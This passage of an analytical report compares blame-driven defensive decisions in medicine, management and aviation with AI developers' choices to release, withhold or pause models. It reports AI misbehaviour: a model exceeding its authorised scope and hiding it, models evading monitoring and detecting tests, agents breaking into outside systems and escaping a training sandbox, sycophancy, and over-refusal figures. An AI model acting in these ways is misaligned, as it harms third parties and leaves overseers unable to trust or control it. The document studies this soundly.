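Military and civilian hospitals may differ in ways unrelated to the law, so comparing only their active-duty patients would not isolate the effect of immunity from lawsuits. Families and retirees can sue over care in either kind of hospital, so any difference in their care should come from the hospitals and not from the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that military hospitals spend 15% less than civilian ones on active-duty patients and 10% less on families and retirees. The effect of immunity from suits by active-duty patients would then be the difference, about 5 percentage points.

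According to NBER's research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), Frakes and Gruber examined the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, focusing on hospital inpatients. One of their comparisons used the closure of several military hospitals during those years, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue. These patients had not chosen to move, so their preferences could not explain a change in their care.

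By either method, patients who could not sue received about 5% less care. They had 22% fewer diagnostic tests. Frakes and Gruber did not find that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital.

Frakes and Gruber's study comes closest to a causal test of all the studies of skilled workers described here. The law changes what a doctor has to fear from a patient without changing the patient's illness, whereas young and old fund managers differ in many ways besides job security. Frakes and Gruber could also check whether the extra care helped patients, and the studies of analysts' dismissals included no similar check. They call their evidence suggestive. Active-duty patients are healthier than most, so few would die with or without an extra test, and a small benefit would be hard to detect. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, and nobody knows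 how the threat of a lawsuit would affect doctors who are paid for each test.

The 5% covers only the effect of legal blame. A doctor with no fear of a lawsuit still has to face superiors, colleagues and the patient's family. The comparison also understates the effect if doctors at military hospitals become cautious because some patients can sue, then treat all their patients the same way. When a family member sues over care at a military hospital, the defendant under American law is the government, not the doctor, so the doctor risks reputation and time more than money, much as an employee of an AI developer would.

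Partial protection from lawsuits may do much less than full immunity. In 2009, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the reduction in defensive medicine from a package of aggressive liability reforms would lower health care costs by only 0.3%, according to the trade publication RevCycleIntelligence. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* notes that most researchers have studied changes in state malpractice law, with inconsistent results. These laws often limit how much a patient can win, which does little to reassure a doctor who mainly fears being accused.

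Defensive treatment may well protect doctors. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* cites research in which doctors who spent about $39,000 per hospital stay had a 0.3% chance of a malpractice claim each year, compared with 1.5% for those who spent about $20,000. Other differences between the doctors could explain part of this gap. But students in Baron and Hershey's study rated physicians much higher if they ordered a useless X-ray, so doctors may be right to expect credit for unnecessary tests.

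The military result suggests that fear of blame has more effect on decisions that take little effort. Ordering a test is easier than changing a treatment, and testing changed much more than total care did. An AI developer worried about blame might likewise add evaluations and documentation to a release without becoming much more likely to withhold the model.

### What doctors and managers say about themselves

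In surveys, most doctors say they practise defensive medicine. The share was 93% among doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania and 60% among the 889 physicians surveyed in *Defensive Medicine in Israel*. In *Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine*, a 2026 survey of 210 doctors, 95% reported at least one practice on a list of things doctors do to protect themselves. The list included practices that may well be good medicine, such as explaining procedures to patients in more detail (89%) and keeping fuller records (71%). Only 44% said they ordered extra tests for legal protection.

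These percentages are compatible with Frakes and Gruber's 5% because the surveys count doctors who ever act defensively, while the military comparison measures how much that behaviour changes care. If every doctor ordered one defensive test a year, a survey would find that 100% practised defensive medicine, but spending would barely change. Surveys also rely on doctors knowing why they ordered a test and being willing to admit it.

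Surveys can cover decisions that leave no useful record. For *C. Y. A* (2018), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They explained what a defensive decision is, then asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% reported five or more. Managers at every level of the hierarchy gave similar answers.

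The figure could be too low, because people may hide such decisions even in an anonymous survey, and senior managers who feared the answers may not have forwarded the invitation to their subordinates. But the survey's wording could also make the figure too high. A manager who chose the best option might still report a defensive component because they also liked that it was easy to defend.

The managers' own examples of defensive decisions mostly involved people around them. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% and pressure from superiors for 19%. One manager kept a senior colleague whom they expected to do serious damage, because moving the person would have caused a confrontation. Parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, despite thinking an external one was better. Few managers mentioned legal consequences. Some blamed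 politics, but managers whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians did not report more defensive decisions than the rest. If AI developers are similar, an evaluator's fear of arguing with the product team may matter as much as a chief executive's fear of bad press.

Artinger and colleagues also point out that managers sometimes hire consultants after making a decision, so that they can blame the consultants if it fails. An AI developer could use an outside auditor in the same way, and the audit would then add to the cost of defensive decisions instead of helping to prevent them.

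Managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that looked for the causes of a failure instead of someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and together, all the factors that Artinger and colleagues measured explained only 13% of the variation between managers. The correlation could also arise because defensive managers create teams that look for culprits, or because unhappy employees give gloomy answers to every question.

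Later research examines psychological safety more closely. This is the belief, shared by a team's members, that the team will not embarrass or punish anyone for admitting mistakes or doubts. *Defensive decision making* (2021), which surveyed people twice to see what came first, links job insecurity to more defensive decisions and psychological safety to fewer. *Coping with uncertainty* reports causal evidence from an experiment in which 315 managers responded to imaginary situations. Such an experiment can show that describing a team as safe changes what managers say they would do, but not what they would do with their own jobs at risk.

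### Who admits mistakes

Psychological safety also matters for disclosure, because an organisation cannot disclose mistakes that its staff have hidden. In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected the better-run units to make fewer errors. Investigators spent six months checking patients' records and collecting reports from staff. Recorded error rates differed about tenfold between units and were higher in those with better leadership and working relationships.

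Edmondson suspected that staff in those units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A researcher who did not know the error rates observed the units, interviewed the staff and ranked the units by how open they were. This ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. The study covered only eight units, and nobody knows how many errors went unrecorded, but the independent ranking makes it hard to believe that the good units were just careless. Many doctors still expect punishment. In *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom*, only 14% of doctors surveyed thought they worked in a blame-free culture.

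In American aviation, formal rules protect people who report mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had little reason to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA, which cannot punish them, to receive the reports. NASA has run the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all send in reports. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public,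 searchable database, and they issue alerts about urgent hazards.

The FAA also offers limited immunity, because confidentiality does not protect a pilot whose mistake it discovers in some other way. It may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must be inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found another violation by the pilot in the previous five years. Immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

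Suppose a pilot has strayed from the assigned altitude and thinks there is a 10% chance that the FAA will notice and suspend their licence for 30 days. If the pilot stays silent, the expected suspension is 3 days. If reporting always led to punishment, the suspension would be 30 days, so a pilot who cared only about self-protection would say nothing. With immunity, reporting has almost no downside and removes the risk of suspension, so it becomes the defensive decision for the same self-interested pilot.

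Because accidents are excluded, pilots are still held accountable partly for outcomes. If two pilots misread the same instruction in the same way, the one who lands safely can get immunity, but the one who hits another aircraft cannot. NASA therefore learns mainly from near misses. This may be a sensible compromise, since accident investigators will examine a crash anyway, while a near miss might go unknown to anyone else without a report.

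People in aviation now send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year, so many professionals will describe their own mistakes when they have confidentiality, immunity and an independent recipient. No comparable group of pilots went without these protections, so it is impossible to say how much each contributes. The system may also work poorly at AI developers, because it protects individuals from a regulator, while AI incident-reporting laws require the company to report. An engineer who admits a mistake to an employer may still lose a promotion even if the law never punishes the company.

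The number of voluntary incident reports doesn't measure how safe flying is, because people choose whether to report and their reasons change. If the FAA installed better equipment for detecting altitude errors, pilots would have more reason to seek immunity by reporting them, and reports would rise even if pilots flew no worse. Several people may also report the same event, and people may not bother to report common ones. The number of separate incidents reported is still a minimum for how often a kind of mistake happens. But a fall in reports could mean either that people are making fewer mistakes or that they have become more afraid to admit them.

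## Decisions to release or withhold a model

Researchers cannot study release decisions the way Romer studied fourth downs, because AI developers have made too few of them and keep many of the relevant test results private. That leaves a handful of well-known cases. A case can help to show whether fear of blame distorted a decision if there is evidence of what the decision-makers believed at the time, what their rivals were doing and whom people would have blamed for a bad result. The best evidence would come from a decision-maker who privately preferred one option but chose another because it was easier to defend.

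Even then, other explanations may fit. A company may release a model to make money, or hold one back because a faulty product would drive customers away. Its leaders may believe they made the best choice, or a government may have pressured them. These motives often lead to the same decision as fear of blame, so the most useful cases are those where the motives favor different decisions, or where only one of them changes.

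### GPT-2 and the cost of going first

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of convincing text. OpenAI first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, a process it called a staged release.

Openly sharing models was routine and expected at the time, and people who worried about the risks met with resistance, according to Shevlane's dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based partly on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field. OpenAI's choice was therefore both cautious and unconventional, whereas a football coach who kicks is following convention.

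After OpenAI went first, some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and others complained that they could not check its work. The company had admitted in its announcement that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model.

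OpenAI's decision to withhold an early model looked foolish to many people because no visible harm followed. But even if the risk of serious misuse had been 5%, there would have been a 95% chance that none occurred. Journalists still bring up the decision. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, an article about another withheld model, Kobie (2026) recalled that OpenAI had called the early model too dangerous to release and later launched ChatGPT.

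A company that wanted only to avoid criticism from other researchers would have published GPT-2 in full. Sincere concern better explains the decision to withhold it, but so does a wish for attention. OpenAI's arrangement for its next model, GPT-3, was easier to defend. From 2020, it kept the model on computers it controlled and let approved customers use it over the internet, so it could charge for access and cut off people who misused the model. Most leading American developers now release their best models this way. Because the arrangement serves both safety and profit, it is hard to tell from a developer's decision to adopt it which of the two the developer cares about.

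### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had chatbot technology, LaMDA, more than a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks after the launch, CNBC reported that employees had asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up if it gave people wrong information, so it was moving more conservatively.

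Dean's answer is unusually direct evidence that reputation affected a decision about release. But he meant the company's reputation, and a search engine loses money when people stop trusting it. Wrong answers from Google would also have misled far more people than the same answers from a small company. So Google could have had good reason to wait even if no executive worried about their own career. The remark also fits Zwiebel's model, since Google had more to lose than a start-up.

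Google then changed course quickly. In January 2023 *The New York Times* described an internal presentation in which the company said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion on 8 February. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway. Bloomberg later reported that a senior manager had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who thought Bard was not ready. She told Bloomberg that senior leaders had made the decision and judged a limited, experimental launch appropriate.

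This case is useful because chatbots still made things up in March, as they had in December, and the main change was that a rival had released one. In the terms of the earlier worked example, ChatGPT made it more embarrassing for Google to hold back and less embarrassing to release a chatbot that made mistakes. But Google had also learned that there was demand for an unreliable chatbot, since more than a hundred million people were reported to be using ChatGPT by early February, and that the mistakes had not caused an obvious disaster. ChatGPT also threatened Google's main source of income. Executives who cared only about profit would therefore have reversed the decision too.

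### Measurements against misgivings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout and explained on 2 May how the update had passed its checks.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, as had the A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery, so the company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

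Launching was much easier to defend than delaying, because a manager who launched could point to charts that anyone in the company could read, while a manager who delayed would have had to cite a few colleagues' unease. But the A/B tests could hardly have detected this fault, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault of this kind, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.27) = 23%. If users like the faulty updates as much as the sound ones, good A/B results leave it at 23%. Delay is then the better choice if a faulty launch does more than about four times as much harm as a delay. Like the useless X-ray in Baron and Hershey's experiment, the A/B tests made a decision look careful without providing the information needed to make it.

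These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the real ones. If the testers felt uneasy about most updates, their warning was weak evidence of a problem, and OpenAI's verdict on its own decision may partly reflect outcome bias. Profit is another possible motive. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people who tried the flattering version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

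OpenAI promised to block future launches based on testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good. This reduces the personal risk for a tester who objects, but the objection will still be hard to defend, will usually have no effect, and will sometimes be wrong.

### When a rival releases first

Google changed its mind after a rival's release, but it had no published rule for doing so. Some safety frameworks now include rules for responding to a rival's release. Besides the main conditions described earlier, OpenAI's April 2025 clause also requires the company to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards before it relaxes its own. OpenAI says it will stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

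Other developers have written versions of the idea into their frameworks. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month counted a model as critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that rivals' models already posed might not count. Anthropic's policy used to let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, an exception much like OpenAI's. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, still lets the company argue from a comparison with rivals, subject to the approval rule described earlier.

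The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if criminals can use another company's model. This depends on whether different companies' safeguards fail on the same requests. Suppose three developers each block 90% of dangerous requests, and a criminal tries all three. If the failures are independent, the criminal has a 27% chance of getting help from at least one. One developer then releases a model that blocks only 70%, which raises the chance to 43%. The other two respond by lowering their own rates to 75%, still above the careless rival's. The chance rises to 53% after the first does so and 61% after the second. Together, the two followers have added slightly more risk than the careless firm did.

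If every request that gets past a 75% filter also gets past a 70% one, the followers add no harm and spare their customers some unnecessary refusals. A developer would need to know which of these cases it is in, and it can learn only part of this by testing a rival's public product.

A clause of this kind turns convention into policy by making other firms' behaviour a formal reason to relax a safeguard. But OpenAI's version restrains the company more than ordinary imitation would, because OpenAI has promised to do better than the competitor it is responding to and to admit publicly that it is relaxing the safeguard. The duty to announce may be the strongest restraint, since journalists would probably treat the announcement as a retreat. It also gives the company a reason to avoid the clause and get the same result less openly, for example by deciding that the model falls just below the threshold.

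### The model OpenAI scrapped

The fullest recent case of a developer holding back a model is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The Next Web (2026) says the company had delayed that release because of the model's hacking ability. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying it took "some extra time" to meet the safety standards for a model that capable.

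OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), it expected a major improvement, especially in tasks the model carries out without human help. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the release. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company's annual developer conference opened the next morning.

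*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: the model had done worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and on another of whether it accurately reported what it had done. The combination is worse than either fault alone, because a user cannot correct an unauthorised action that the model has hidden. Kobie reports that Jain also described a trade-off, in which a model that stops too readily at the edge of its instructions becomes lazy and gives up on tasks when it meets an obstacle.

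OpenAI's models had recently broken into outside organisations' systems, including government websites, when it announced the delay. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as part of a broader push within the industry to slow development. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The model often seemed aware it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

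A release would have been very hard to defend under these conditions. If GPT-6.1 Astra had then broken into another company's systems, reporters would have found that OpenAI's own tests had shown this risk. The earlier incidents had also changed what people would expect of the company, much as a lost match changed what the Dutch students expected of a football coach.

But sincere judgement would also have led OpenAI to scrap Astra 6.1. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thinks OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, but argues that no private company should have the power to make it. He anticipates the accusation that OpenAI was trying to attract interest in its models, and replies that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems and users were promising to switch to Anthropic. These reactions make a pure publicity motive less likely, but OpenAI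 may still have had a commercial one, since businesses might not pay for a model that ignores instructions and hides the fact.

The reaction also qualifies the earlier point that a developer gets little credit for holding back. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments on 29 September. Fazl Barez of Oxford University called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as a small step and asked for government-led regulation. All three could give credit because OpenAI had named the faults. But Baronchelli pointed out that the published information did not include how likely the model was to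 cause harm, so none of them could judge whether the benefits of releasing it outweighed the risk.

OpenAI kept the same base model for future versions. It released a cheaper relative, GPT-6.1 Terra, whose safety report, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, no more than seven weeks after the earliest date on which the scrapped model could have appeared. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The delay was short, and OpenAI may have expected that when it made the decision. A small risk of serious harm is enough to justify waiting a few weeks.

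The table shows what OpenAI reported about the three models. The entries for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from its safety report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| Model | Better or similar | Worse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Stayed within its authorised scope more reliably | Harder to monitor through its written reasoning | Released |
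| GPT-6.1 Astra, compared with GPT-6 Astra | Expected to be much better at unassisted tasks | Exceeded its scope more; reported its actions less accurately | Scrapped |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most tests of alignment | More likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports; better at evading monitoring in some tests | Released |

GPT-6.2 Astra thus had a fault that resembled one of the reasons for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder, in which case OpenAI applied the same standard both times, or OpenAI may have applied a looser standard once the pressure of September had eased. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell. Even those scores might mislead, because training a model to do better on a test may leave the underlying problem in place, as Barez had noted in September. OpenAI also found more signs that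 GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects such test results to become more misleading.

One episode before the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI took outside warnings seriously. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received early access on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant without the usual filters that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, the checks meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused all the requests even without the filters, though it could have argued that no fix was needed because every variant with the full set of safeguards had refused. Such a fix is far less disruptive than cancelling a launch. It was an added precaution, like the extra tests that doctors order when patients can sue, but it fixed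 an actual weakness.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in 2025, when the measurements favoured release, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, when they counted against it. Both decisions followed the evidence that would look best in a later inquiry, and in at least the second case that evidence was also good. A launch that OpenAI stopped because a few testers disliked the model, despite good measurements, would be more informative about whether the company makes defensive decisions.

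### Refusals of harmless requests

A developer can also release a model but make it refuse too many requests. If a model helps with an attack and someone can trace the attack to that help, it makes news. When a model refuses a harmless request, only the user sees the mistake, and they usually reword the request or try another product.

Benchmarks have made needless refusals easier to see. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. OR-Bench, a later and much larger test, found that among more than 20 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. A developer that feared blame for harmful answers could therefore protect itself by making its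 model refuse more, but its users would generally have more harmless requests refused as well.

The trade-off has since become less severe. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters designed to stop people from extracting information about weapons. The filters cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A version that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If nearly all the refused requests are harmless, the first version adds about 38,000 needless refusals per ten million requests, and the second makes about 5,000. If the first version stops one serious attack in those ten million requests, it is worth having only if the attack would do more than 38,000 times as much damage as one needless refusal. An attack with a biological weapon obviously would. A minor fraud might not, but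 a newspaper would still report only the fraud and not the refusals.

Some groups of users lose much more than these averages suggest. At its launch, GPT-6 Astra refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are short programs that show a security flaw is real. Attackers could use these programs, but so could people who have to persuade a company to repair its software. OpenAI says the stricter safeguards on GPT-6.2 may also constrain some security research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). If a flaw stays open because a defender could not get help, and someone exploits it a year later, hardly anyone will connect the break-in with the refusal.

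OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones, but it gives no figures. Mowshowitz notes that with GPT-6.2, the company adjusted which high-risk requests its models refuse after finding that they had become easier to trick. Refusing more requests is a reasonable fix, but it replaces visible errors, where the model gives a harmful answer, with invisible ones, where it refuses a harmless request.

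Customers limit how cautious a developer can make a released model. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers complained of the models getting stuck in loops or stopping before they finished a task. Such complaints appear within hours of a launch, and people can compare the model with a rival's, so unnecessary caution is much more visible in a released model than in a decision to withhold one.

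### What fits the models, and what is missing

The record best fits one of the economists' five predictions, that blame pushes people to follow convention, which is not always cautious. Google held back while other large companies did, then released after ChatGPT came out. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model and slowed its training, and Anthropic delayed releases in November. The timing also fits the prediction that followers wait and then move together. Google and Microsoft announced chatbots within two days of each other in February 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Baidu presented new models in the same week that March.

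Both clusters could be spurious herding, in which everyone reacts to the same news. All of these companies learned from ChatGPT at once that there was a large market, and every developer learned something from the 2026 break-ins about the dangers of models that act on their own. Competition can also produce a cluster without any concern for reputation. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1, soon after Altman had declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 Pro. An executive told reporters that the launch was not a direct result of the code red (Fortune, 2025), but outsiders cannot check this.

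The GPT-2 case fits the prediction that going first is penalized, but OpenAI went first anyway, which a model based only on career concerns would not predict. The cases provide almost no evidence on whether insecure people conform more, because they describe companies and a few senior executives. Nobody has compared evaluators who fear for their jobs with evaluators who do not.

The cases are also a poor sample, because they became famous when a company departed from convention, reversed itself or made a mistake. Few people write about a developer that releases a mediocre model because everyone else has released one, although this may be the most common form of defensive decision. Much of the evidence about motives comes from the companies, which choose what to explain and usually explain it after they know the result. Dean's remark is valuable partly because he made it to employees before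 Google changed course.

Evidence of what staff privately believe would be the most useful addition. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that some staff think unreleased models at their companies would be unsafe to release. As long as the companies hold those models back, the report shows no conflict between private belief and official decision. The most worried employees may also be the most likely to talk to a journalist. But the staff formed their opinions before anyone knew how a release would turn out. If one of the companies later releases such a model without fixing what worried them, researchers could ask whether the test results or competitors' products had changed in the meantime.

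## Decisions to pause training

When a developer withholds a finished model, its staff can measure how dangerous that model is. A pause in training comes earlier, when the dangerous model may not exist yet. If the pause prevents an accident, nobody finds out, including the people who ordered it. Suppose a pause removes a 4% chance of a serious accident. In 96 cases out of 100 there would have been no accident anyway, and nobody can tell those cases from the four in which the pause prevented one.

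The losses from pausing training are much easier to see and trace than the harm a pause might prevent. The next model arrives late, customers try a rival's, and everyone in the company knows who stopped the work. A chief executive who pauses alone cannot defend the decision by saying the rest of the industry did the same. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction, also makes it easier to let a training run continue.

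Outsiders can see a release but not a training run, so a developer can avoid some of this blame by pausing for a week without telling anyone. It can also announce a pause that delays nothing, because it had planned no training for those weeks.

By mid-2026, many people in the industry thought that progress might soon have to slow down, but that no single company could risk going first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this view on 30 July. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had unilaterally paused some of its training.

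### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

During a test in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Its staff had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required.

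Anthropic took the opposite position a week later, on 14 August. It argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons, and said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI told reporters the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Three weeks later, another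 Fortune (2026) article reported that the company had attributed the pause to that incident.

The next pause followed a failure on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the network's filters and reached the public internet. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the wider pause came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing cases of its agents behaving unexpectedly on US government websites. Three days later OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

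OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the meantime it had cut its training systems off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of them. The agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about. These included escapes from isolated virtual machines and new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

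On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had acted "proactively" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was separate from Anthropic's pause in releases, though some news reports conflated the two. Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models until it could improve the programs that detect misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of another model, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay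 for latest frontier model to address security*.

### A 7% rise in Anthropic's shares

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the delay was announced. If investors were rewarding the delay, pausing unilaterally would be easier to defend than it seems.

To test whether news moved a share price, economists use months of earlier trading to estimate how much the price normally changes in a day and how closely it follows the market. They then check whether the change on the day of the news was unusual. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so nobody had the data to do this. If a typical daily change (one standard deviation) was 5%, the price would rise or fall by at least 7% on about one day in six without any special cause.

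Investors also had other news to react to. Over the weekend, people in the industry had spread rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought them overblown, but an investor who believed them might have bought the shares. In his essay, Amodei also proposed new laws and announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Investors may also have welcomed the delay only because they had feared a longer one.

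Even if the delay raised the price, this would show only that investors expected the delay to be good for Anthropic's profits. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm own no shares in the company. But executives at other companies may cite the rise when justifying a pause to their boards, just as basketball coaches read too much into a one-point defeat.

### Lone and joint pauses

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both refused. The choice facing two AI developers might look like this, using invented figures.

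| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| **A continues** | 4 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. B faces the same payoffs, so both continue and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

Blame can make this problem better or worse. Suppose a developer that continues while its rival pauses looks reckless, and this lowers its payoff by 2. Continuing alone then has a payoff of only 2, so each developer prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause. If neither expects that, both still continue. To pause together, they need only a way to reassure each other, whereas in the original game each would break an agreement to pause even if it trusted the other to keep it. If people instead blame the developer that pauses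 alone for falling behind, pausing first becomes even less attractive.

A joint pause thus protects executives from blame, since nobody can accuse one of them of falling behind rivals who also paused. There is also a good argument for a joint pause that doesn't depend on reputation. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic's leaders might think there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. In that case, stopping alone could make a good outcome less likely.

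To extend the example, suppose a pause would raise the 80% to 82% if Anthropic keeps its lead, but lower it to 60% if Anthropic loses it. The pause is worthwhile only if the risk of losing the lead is below 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. If every developer paused for the same time, Anthropic could get the improvement without risking its lead. However, the argument depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals. OpenAI's leaders may believe the same about their own company. If so, at least one of the two companies is wrong, and both will refuse to pause alone.

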